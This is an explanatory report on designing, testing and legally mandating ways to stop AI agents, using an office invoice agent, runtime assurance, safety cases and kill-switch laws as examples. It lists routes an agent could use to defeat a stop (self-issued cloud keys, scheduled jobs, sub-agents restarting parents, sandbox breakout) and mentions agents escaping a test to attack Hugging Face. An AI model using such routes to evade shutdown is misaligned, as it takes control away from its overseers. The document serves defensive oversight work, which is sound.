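Aircraft engineers have a method, called runtime assurance, for using a controller they can't fully verify. In the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine while a simple monitor checks for danger. If the machine comes too close to a limit, a switch hands control to a backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre: the jet rolls, then pulls up. Some engineers put nearly all the verification work into the monitor, the switch and the backup, so that they can certify an aircraft whose main controller would not pass on its own. The aviation standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, was published in 2017 and revised in 2021.

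Suppose one of the warehouse's driverless trucks travels at up to 2 metres a second and its brakes stop it within 50 centimetres. A monitor measures the distance to the nearest wall ten times a second. The truck can cover 20 centimetres between two checks, so the monitor has to brake as soon as a check shows less than 70 centimetres of free space. That threshold doesn't depend on the planner that steers the truck, so the monitor would brake at the same distance even if the planner were much more capable or its goal were to hit the wall.

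*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers don't need to verify the backup in advance either. Its method checks commands while the machine is running and needs no information about how either controller works internally. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 jets and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

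The truck's guarantee survives a new planner, but it can fail after other changes. With a heavier load, the truck might need 80 centimetres to stop and would hit the wall, even though its software hadn't changed. The sensor might miss a glass door. The monitor may also unintentionally depend on the planner, for example if it gets its distances from the planner's image processing. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that engineers must then either move that processing out of the complex part, here the planner, or verify the complex part as strictly as the monitor.

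### A gate for payments

The office can put a similar guard between its invoice agent and the bank. A small program, the payment gate, holds the only key to the bank account. It accepts an order only if the payee is on an approved list and the order wouldn't take the day's total above 20,000 euros. It sends all other orders to the accountant. The agent therefore can't send more than 20,000 euros a day, whichever model it uses. Setting the daily limit to zero stops all new payments at once.

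This holds only while the gate is the sole route to the money and the agent can't change the gate's settings or data. If the gate reads its list of approved payees from a supplier database that the agent can edit, the agent can approve its own payees. If somebody saves a company credit card in the agent's browser, the agent can pay without going through the gate. The guarantee therefore survives gains in the model's ability as long as both conditions hold, but a single new connection can break one of them.

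A simple gate also can't tell a genuine bill from a skilful forgery. The office could have a second AI model judge each bill, but this gives a weaker guarantee. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud systems, and acknowledges that the gate's judgement of what a change means remains probabilistic. A second copy of the agent's model would be a particularly poor judge, because it would tend to make the same mistakes. *GURU* (2026) identifies software faults shared by identical copies as the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants.

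### An argument that reopens when an assumption fails

The office needs a record of what its stop depends on to tell when a change matters. Safety engineers keep such a record in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that engineers should maintain it from the start of development until they retire the system.

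For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that no new payment order reaches the bank more than 60 seconds after a stop. The evidence could be 300 varied test stops without a failure, which would put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. One assumption is that the gate holds the only bank key. A program can check this every night by comparing the bank's list of active keys with the office's own. If the program finds an extra key, the office has to treat the stop as unproven until somebody removes the key or repeats the tests with it.

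UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, sets the same condition in general terms. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) summarises the standard as requiring valid evidence for every claim.

Developers of the most capable AI models have adopted safety cases only recently. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a safety case after release as a research question. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer has to show that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that measurements from daily use stay within preset limits.

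Comparing a new version with the old one can miss a decline in how reliably the system stops. Suppose the old version ignores 1 of 100 stop requests in testing and the new one ignores 5 of 100. That difference is not significant by the usual statistical test, so a stop that now fails five times as often could pass. Several small declines in a row could also pass, as with the robot's grip updates. Setting a fixed limit on the failure rate, and running enough trials to show that each version meets it, avoids both problems.

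Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), it was unclear whether the argument covered only the model or also its tools, memory and harness. The company tested the model alone, although a harness can supply knowledge about the surroundings that the model lacks. The case was meant to cover "immediate successors" within four months, but DeepMind specified no measurable result that would end it sooner. Without such limits, the reviewers warn, even a good safety case "degrades silently". They recommend naming the model version, the setting and the level of ability beyond which the argument no longer applies.

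Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that most safety cases for advanced AI treat a system as safe because its developer found no problem at release, whereas an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case written only to justify a decision already made. The invoice agent's case could become paper safety too if nobody had to act when the nightly check found an extra key.

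An agent can also change without any update. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that agents keep information from one session to the next, so an agent in use may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. If the invoice agent's notes include "the accountant often cancels by mistake, so check twice", it may be slower to stop than a fresh copy. The office should run its stop tests with the agent's current memory and save earlier versions of that memory so it can restore them. The Singapore document also says that monitoring for such drift must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's reports.

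### Five new tools for the invoice agent

Suppose the first version of the invoice agent ran as one process and could only read bills and send orders to the gate. The office stopped it by ending that process. Over the next year, the office gives the agent email, a shell, a cloud account, scheduled jobs and sub-agents. The old test still passes after each addition because it only checks that the process ends. The office needs a new test each time, run on a copy of the system with a dummy bank that records orders without moving money.

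| Addition | Condition that fails | Test that reveals it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The end state is safe: a colleague may act on a message sent just before the stop | End the process during an exchange with a tester, and see whether a request to pay still arrives | Hold outgoing mail for ten minutes in a queue that the stop empties, and warn recent recipients |
| Shell | The stop reaches everything: programs started from the shell can outlive the process | Have the agent start a program that writes the time to a file every minute, then see whether the file keeps growing | Run the agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and shut down all of it from outside |
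| Cloud account | The stop path is independent: the agent can issue itself keys that the office doesn't know about | Use the agent's key to create a second key, run the stop and try the second key | Issue a key that can't create others, in a separate account that the office can close |
| Scheduled jobs | The stop reaches everything: a job may start weeks later | Stop the copy, move its clock forward 40 days and record what starts | Let jobs run only with a daily permit, which the stop withdraws |
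| Sub-agents | The system doesn't work against the stop: a sub-agent may restart its parent to finish the task | Stop the parent while it is handing over work, and watch for restarts and new orders at the dummy bank | Give sub-agents keys that expire with the parent's, and no right to start other agents |

Shell access can weaken the stop's independence as well as its reach. If the program that ends the agent runs under the same user account as the agent, the agent can edit or delete it. A tester can check this by trying to change the stop program from the agent's shell. The clock test has to run for 40 days because a shorter one could miss a job that runs only at the end of the month.

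Tools that are safe separately can defeat a stop when combined. If the office revokes the agent's cloud password but leaves its email working, the agent may be able to request a password reset from the cloud provider and read the reply. With a shell, it may be able to add jobs to the computer's scheduler, which runs them without checking for the daily permit. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) makes the same point about machines, that guarding each component separately doesn't secure the whole system because the components interact. Five tools form ten pairs and 32 possible combinations, counting the one with no tools. The office can reasonably test every pair and the full set, and have the stop close the email account first.

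Each new tool or credential therefore needs its own way to be withdrawn, which somebody has to test before the agent gets access. It helps to keep a register that lists, for each permission, what it allows, who can withdraw it, how long that takes and when somebody last did it. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a similar map of an agent's models, tools, permissions and schedules, with checks that run periodically and after changes. Those checks are meant to detect when an agent has stopped working, but the office can use the same map to check that the agent can still be stopped. Perez goes further and wants the law to require a working stop at every point where somebody could halt an agent.

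Permissions can also expire by default. For example, the agent could lose access to the cloud account 90 days after the last successful test of withdrawing that access. If the office forgets to repeat the test, the agent then loses the account, rather than keeping access that the office may be unable to withdraw. But a permission may lapse on the busiest day of the month, so the office needs a reminder and somebody who can run the test at short notice.

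### Abilities that should trigger new tests

Nobody grants an agent a new ability, so it doesn't appear in the register as a new connection does, and the office has to test for it. One test is to leave a decoy key in an old file and count how often the agent finds and uses it. Another is to block a payment and see whether the agent looks for a way around the block. The office can set a threshold for each test in advance, say 1 run in 100. If a new model crosses it, the office repeats all the stop tests or removes the agent's shell access.

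The threshold has to leave a margin because the model may improve before the next test. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds for this. If a model stays below one, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level either. The external reviewers object that the company is meanwhile trying to add some of the same abilities, such as planning and understanding other people's beliefs, because they make a product more useful. Similarly, the office buys a better model to search old files and solve unexpected problems, and those abilities also help an agent get around a stop.

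In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from METR, which evaluates AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, a time horizon would grow by a fifth in a month, triple in six months and increase tenfold between yearly checks. It would more than double in the four months for which Google DeepMind's safety case was to hold.

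A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't make a stop fail ten times as often. Revoking a key at the bank works equally well against a model with a longer horizon, unless the model can get another key. The trend also describes successive models, so an agent that keeps the same model doesn't improve with it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, and not how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 27 hours may leave the office far less time than that to notice a problem.

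Any part of the argument that relies on the agent being unable to do something can quickly go out of date. Suppose breaking out of the virtual machine would take a skilled person 108 hours, four times the current horizon. If the trend continues, new models will reach that length after two doublings, or about seven months. A yearly check could find a comfortable margin today and still leave the office unprotected for almost five months before the next check. A breakout could come even sooner, because the horizon refers to a 50% success rate. An agent that succeeds in only one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of breaking out at least once in ten attempts.

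The growth rate of time horizons seems better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the horizons would still grow between about eightfold and thirteenfold a year. But a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date for reaching any given threshold by more than four months. The office should therefore test the break-out directly instead of inferring it from a published horizon.

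Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such measurements greatly overstate what models do in practice. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's work were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. These gaps are a good reason not to expect tenfold growth in everything an invoice agent does, but they are less reassuring about tampering, because finding a key or editing a settings file is a well-defined software task with a clear result, much like those METR uses.

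### When to test, and how much

Most tests should follow a change rather than a yearly schedule, because a supplier may replace its model at any time of year. The office can also reuse any evidence the change doesn't affect.

| Event | What to test again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or reasoning setting | Typed stop requests, the decoy key, break-out attempts and stops in the middle of a job | Revocation of listed keys and the limits in the payment gate |
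| New tool or wider permission | Its withdrawal, its pairings with other tools, and the complete stop | Withdrawal of each other tool separately |
| New harness version | The complete stop, including attempts to restart | Revocation by the bank and the mail provider |
| No known change | Lists of keys and jobs every night, and the complete stop every month | Everything else, until a check fails |

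The last row is necessary because people forget to report changes. Suppose that about twice a year, somebody grants a permission that defeats the stop and doesn't record it. If we apply the reasoning used for proof tests on shutdown valves, the stop would be broken about 57% of the time with yearly checks, 8% with monthly checks, and 0.3% with nightly checks. These figures assume that the check always finds the fault and that somebody repairs it at once.

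A supplier may also replace the model without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out. To detect this, the office could send a test copy of the agent 50 stop requests a day. If the new model ignored 10% of them, the office would almost certainly notice on the first day. If it ignored 1%, the chance of noticing would be 39% on the first day and 97% within a week. Because the daily test can take days to catch a small change, the office still needs to run the complete set of tests when the supplier announces an update.

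### What developers disclose about stopping

An office that buys an agent needs the developer's help to fill in its register. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that could act autonomously had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment, which makes a manager more hesitant to stop one. Two browser agents, from Browser Use and Perplexity, gave users no easy way to intervene between the first instruction and the end of the task.

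The researchers read documents and tried some demonstrations but didn't test the agents' behaviour. An agent may therefore have a stop that the documents don't describe, and a documented stop may end only the visible session. The researchers sent their findings to the developers for correction, but only four developers gave substantive comments.

Other safety information was scarcer. Of the index's 240 safety fields, eight for each agent, 135 were empty. Developers documented a sandbox or virtual machine for nine agents and third-party testing for three. Twenty agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. For many of these products, a customer can therefore find instructions for adding a tool more easily than evidence that the stop still works afterwards. The office has to produce that evidence itself or ask for it in the contract.

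### Cost and delay

The main objection to repeated checking is that people can't keep up with the changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that safety cases traditionally assume a fairly stable system and changes that people manage, and that AI-assisted development may move too fast for people to update the cases by hand. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. Repeating that review for every monthly update would take about four people working full time.

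Outside testing also causes delays. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't measure every release. In 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. A two-week delay matters little if the safety margin is several months, but the size of the gap is unknown if nobody measures the model.

One way to make re-checking easier is to repeat less of it. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) proposes automatically identifying, for each change, which claims it affects, which evidence developers can reuse and which they must produce again. How much this reduces the work depends on the design of the stop. If the office relies on the agent to obey a typed request, every new model makes the office's main evidence out of date. If it relies instead on the payment gate and on keys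 that the bank can revoke, a new model affects a much smaller part of the argument.

The office can also install a new model on the day of release but keep the gate's limit at zero until the tests are complete. Until then, the agent prepares payments and the accountant sends them. This gives the accountant perhaps two weeks of extra work but doesn't delay the model's other benefits. The safeguard fails if a manager who is tired of approving payments raises the limit early, so someone else should control the setting.

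Most of the remaining work will probably be automated. An AI system can write and run thousands of stop tests overnight, which would make frequent checks practical even for a small office. But *Accountable partial understanding* warns that AI tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence about AI systems. If the invoice agent's own model writes the tests, it may leave out the cases it handles badly. A person should choose at least some of the cases, and an ordinary program that the agent can't change should count the orders that reach the dummy bank.

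## Who may order an AI system stopped, and how the order is carried out

A stop button can pass every test and still go unused. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past without pressing the marked stop button. Perez, a law professor, recounts that a transit employee finally stopped the escalator and that McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

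An escalator is about the easiest machine to stop, because anyone nearby can see the danger and is allowed to press the button, and pressing it is generally safe. An AI agent is harder to stop because the person who notices a problem may not be the one who can act on it. An accountant who sees that an invoice agent is paying the wrong firm may have no access to the bank keys, and the administrator who can revoke them may not know that anything is wrong.

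### Four questions about any stop

Perez examines stops by asking what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts.

| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole machine at once | The process, in a set order | Separate parts, held by different companies |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Each company, for its own part |
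| What evidence justifies it? | Visible danger | Limits set in advance | Mostly the company's own judgement |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Trained operators' and officials' | Unsettled, because developer, deployer and user each know only part |

The person who first sees a danger often can't safely order a stop. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the operator in charge of the unit order one. An office using an AI agent could likewise let anyone, including a supplier, report a suspicious payment, but let only a few named people halt the agent.

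Public officials' power to stop an operation varies by industry. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, if going to court is impracticable. Nobody in the United States has a comparable power written for AI, so the government used an export law when it wanted to stop two AI models in June 2026.

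### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It offered the same model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5's filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days later, the Commerce Department issued the order that barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It never published the order or stated its legal basis.

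Everyone lost access because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in the 90 minutes it reportedly had. An email address and a payment card don't show which passport a customer holds, and nobody can collect that information from so many users that quickly. A provider that wants to be able to halt only some uses of its model has to collect the necessary records beforehand.

As worded, the order also barred foreign nationals from the model that Anthropic needed to fix, possibly including some of the engineers who understood the safeguards best.

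Anthropic disputed the evidence, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Service resumed in stages. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. It was sensible to base the restart on specific evidence, although blocking one bypass doesn't show that there are no others.

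The withdrawal showed that a provider can stop serving a model at very short notice. But it was an easy case in important ways. Anthropic ran the models itself and complied, and the government's concern was that people would misuse them. Neither side had to deal with an agent that had copied itself or was resisting being stopped.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, to find out what usually stops a harmful AI system. He developed his method on 80 of its 1,480 incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400, following the same fixed instructions. He excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

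In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A later apology, software patch or lawsuit didn't count as a stop, nor did withdrawing a system after the harm was complete.

In the other 241 incidents, an institution usually stopped the system. Companies and other private organisations did so in 76 cases, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it produced racist messages. In 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32 cases.

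Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 involved a stop that somebody could have used but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. What was missing depended on the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

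American courts used risk scores from a program called COMPAS in bail and sentencing decisions for years, despite documented errors and racial bias. Stopping their use would have been technically easy, but no institution was responsible for suspending them. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the obstacle was technical. The car's Autopilot didn't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, and an automatic stop would have needed hazard detection that didn't yet exist.

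These results depend on many difficult judgements. The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but two coders who each answered "no stop" at random 80% of the time would agree in at least 64%. The models agreed less often, in 60% of incidents, on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance, and personally decided the disputed cases that involved physical harm or autonomous systems. Agreement between the two models is weak evidence that either is right. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mostly because they were hard or important, and changed five.

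Perez found that legal authority was missing in 80% of the 632 cases, but that share depends heavily on one coding rule. He counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because no law gave victims a remedy that worked across borders, though he acknowledges that reliable screening isn't technically feasible either. If all 236 informational cases counted as legal gaps were counted as technical gaps instead, the share would fall to 43%. The finding that physical harms mostly lack a technical stop doesn't depend on this rule.

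The database also leaves out stops that worked so early that nobody reported an incident, so 80% isn't the failure rate of AI stops in general. And it contains little about agents like the one in the office. Autonomous systems lacked the technical means to stop in 30 incidents, but only six of those involved software agents. Perez found two incidents in which a system resisted a stop. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022.

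### What existing laws require

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those apply to an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese one. The others mostly suspend a service or revoke a licence. None of the forty fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must keep or when the system may restart.

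Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state. Article 26(5) requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to suspend its use if they have reason to consider that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Both duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

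Together, these articles make someone responsible for building a way to stop the system and someone responsible for using it. But they don't specify who inside the company may give the order, how strong the evidence has to be, or what a safe state is for a particular system. Public authorities may not operate the stop themselves. National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within a period they set, which may be as long as 15 working days. By comparison, the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted three days. The European Commission can separately require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models.

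In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the responsible minister may only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an official could order a company to use one that it was never required to build.

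Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is the clearest about who must act. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives that would create an explicit power to stop AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

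These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop running the model, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after determining that one of four things had happened:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
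- unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, for example if the system gained unauthorised access to its own weights

Only the second of the four kinds of serious incident requires deaths or damage, so the Secretary could often act before anyone was hurt. But none of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion makes sense because testers try to provoke models into resisting shutdown, and companies would have a reason to test less if every success counted as a serious incident.

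*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the bill might not have applied to either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, so the company could have argued that the bill's exclusion for testing covered them even after they escaped. Excluding only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment would close this gap. In the Anthropic case, the government's stated concern was that people could get around the safeguards, which isn't on the bill's list.

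The bill doesn't require companies to test their shutdown capability. The government would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down and would audit a company only after the company reported carrying out an order. The first full test could therefore come in a real emergency. A technical defect would also not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. If a shutdown failed when ordered, the company could argue that it had only just discovered the defect. A company that tested regularly could not make that argument, so the clause gives companies a slight incentive not to test.

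Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine would be ruinous. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, and paying it might be cheaper than a shutdown. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

Congress hadn't passed the bill when Perez reviewed American law in early October. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats take over the majority in January. If the bill isn't law when the new Congress begins, it lapses and someone has to introduce it again.

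The bill also targets the companies that run large models. Perez proposes a public emergency power that extends to infrastructure, which would matter if an agent were running on rented machines beyond its developer's control.

### California and the United Kingdom

California tried to require a shutdown capability two years earlier. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers, before they began training a large model, to be able to shut it down promptly and fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

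In September 2026, Newsom revived the idea, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for recommendations by 16 November on several possible changes to state law, including a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. This verification would supply the testing that the federal bill lacks. Jason Goldman, one of the advisers, said that whether a model can be reliably shut down is among the hardest questions in AI safety governance, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

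California published recommendations on 18 November that would require companies to have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They are summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state needs new legislation before it can use the emergency power. The independent verifiers aren't in place yet either, since the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving them.

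*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee explains that the government's AI Security Institute isn't a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so nobody is guaranteed to act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It adds that American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British stop order might therefore cut off access within the country but leave the model running abroad.

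Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This is a principle for governments to agree on, and it doesn't give any official the power to halt a system.

### Mistaken and political stops

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Escalator stop buttons raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. After an escalator strangled someone, the authority put up prominent signs for the buttons.

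How much evidence a stop needs depends on what it costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile on average if:

p > C ÷ H

Suppose halting the invoice agent for an afternoon costs the office 200 euros of extra work, and the agent could lose the full 20,000 euros that the payment gate allows in a day. The accountant should stop it if the chance of a real problem is above 1%. If other services depend on the agent and halting it costs 8,000 euros, the threshold rises to 40%. By limiting disruption, a good fallback also lets people stop the agent on weaker evidence, which usually means sooner.

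Whoever decides whether to shut down a system may not bear the consequences of both stopping it and leaving it running. A company loses revenue during a shutdown, while much of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on others, so the company is likely to wait too long. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but not for a needless shutdown, may act too soon.

An official may also order a stop for political reasons, such as punishing a company that criticises the government or helping a competitor, and secret evidence would make this hard to detect. The June order doesn't prove such a motive, but the government disclosed so little that outsiders couldn't rule one out. Technical advice would help, provided it stays independent. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, were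 recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The Kill Switch Act has some safeguards. The Secretary would have to consult two other senior officials and report to Congress on the reasons for each order. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would have to obey the order in the meantime, which is reasonable in an emergency because a dangerous agent could do a lot of damage during the review. But if the Secretary didn't answer the request for reconsideration within five days, it would count as refused, and the order would have no end date. An automatic expiry, like the 60-day limit under the Clean Air Act, would make the government justify a long shutdown with better evidence than it had on the first day.

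### Preparing to give the order

Having a stop and a duty to use it doesn't ensure that people will use it. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites research that they do so only about 3% of the time. They tend to continue because stopping feels like a failure and landing anyway usually works out.

To make the decision easier, the office should name in advance a person on duty and a deputy who may halt the invoice agent without asking a manager. If each is reachable 90% of the time and their absences are unrelated, both will be unreachable 1% of the time. But both are probably asleep at two in the morning, so the nightly job needs an automatic limit. The office should also promise not to punish anyone for a needless stop made in good faith. It should require a signature or call-back so that a stranger can't give the order.

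A written plan should set the order of the steps. The person on duty first sets the payment gate's limit to zero and revokes the agent's keys, which ends the immediate danger. They then copy the virtual machine, including its memory, before switching it off, because switching it off would erase part of the evidence. The Kill Switch Act similarly requires companies to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users and confirm that they have carried out the shutdown order. A preserved agent can run again, so the copy should be kept in offline storage that no single person can open.

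Confirmation should come from outside the stopped system where possible. The bank can check whether any new orders have arrived. It is much harder to confirm that someone has permanently deleted a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a photo company, Everalbum, to delete algorithms it had developed with improperly obtained face data. Perez points out that the regulator relied on the company's own sworn statement, since an outsider can't easily tell whether a copy survives.

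A rehearsal shows whether staff can carry out the shutdown plan. Someone plants a false payment in a test copy of the system, without warning the staff, and times each step. Suppose it takes 20 minutes for anyone to notice, 15 to reach the person on duty, 2 to revoke the keys and 8 to get confirmation from the bank. The agent's five copies together send one order a minute, so they send 37 orders before the keys stop working. A faster way to revoke keys would prevent at most two of those orders, while an alarm that detected the false payment within a minute would prevent 19.

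Staff also need to rehearse the fallback. Once a quarter, they could turn the agent off and pay a day's bills by hand to find out which passwords and skills they have lost. The Kill Switch Act suggests moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the AI system. An earlier version may have the same fault, so the office still needs a way to make urgent payments without any model.

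The office should write down the conditions for a restart in advance, before a pile of unpaid bills puts anyone under pressure. It could require that someone has identified the cause, that the repair works when testers repeat the incident, and that the complete stop has passed its tests again. Somebody also has to clear the queue of interrupted jobs. If nobody can find the cause, the agent can return with fewer permissions. In either case, its payment limit should rise from zero in steps.
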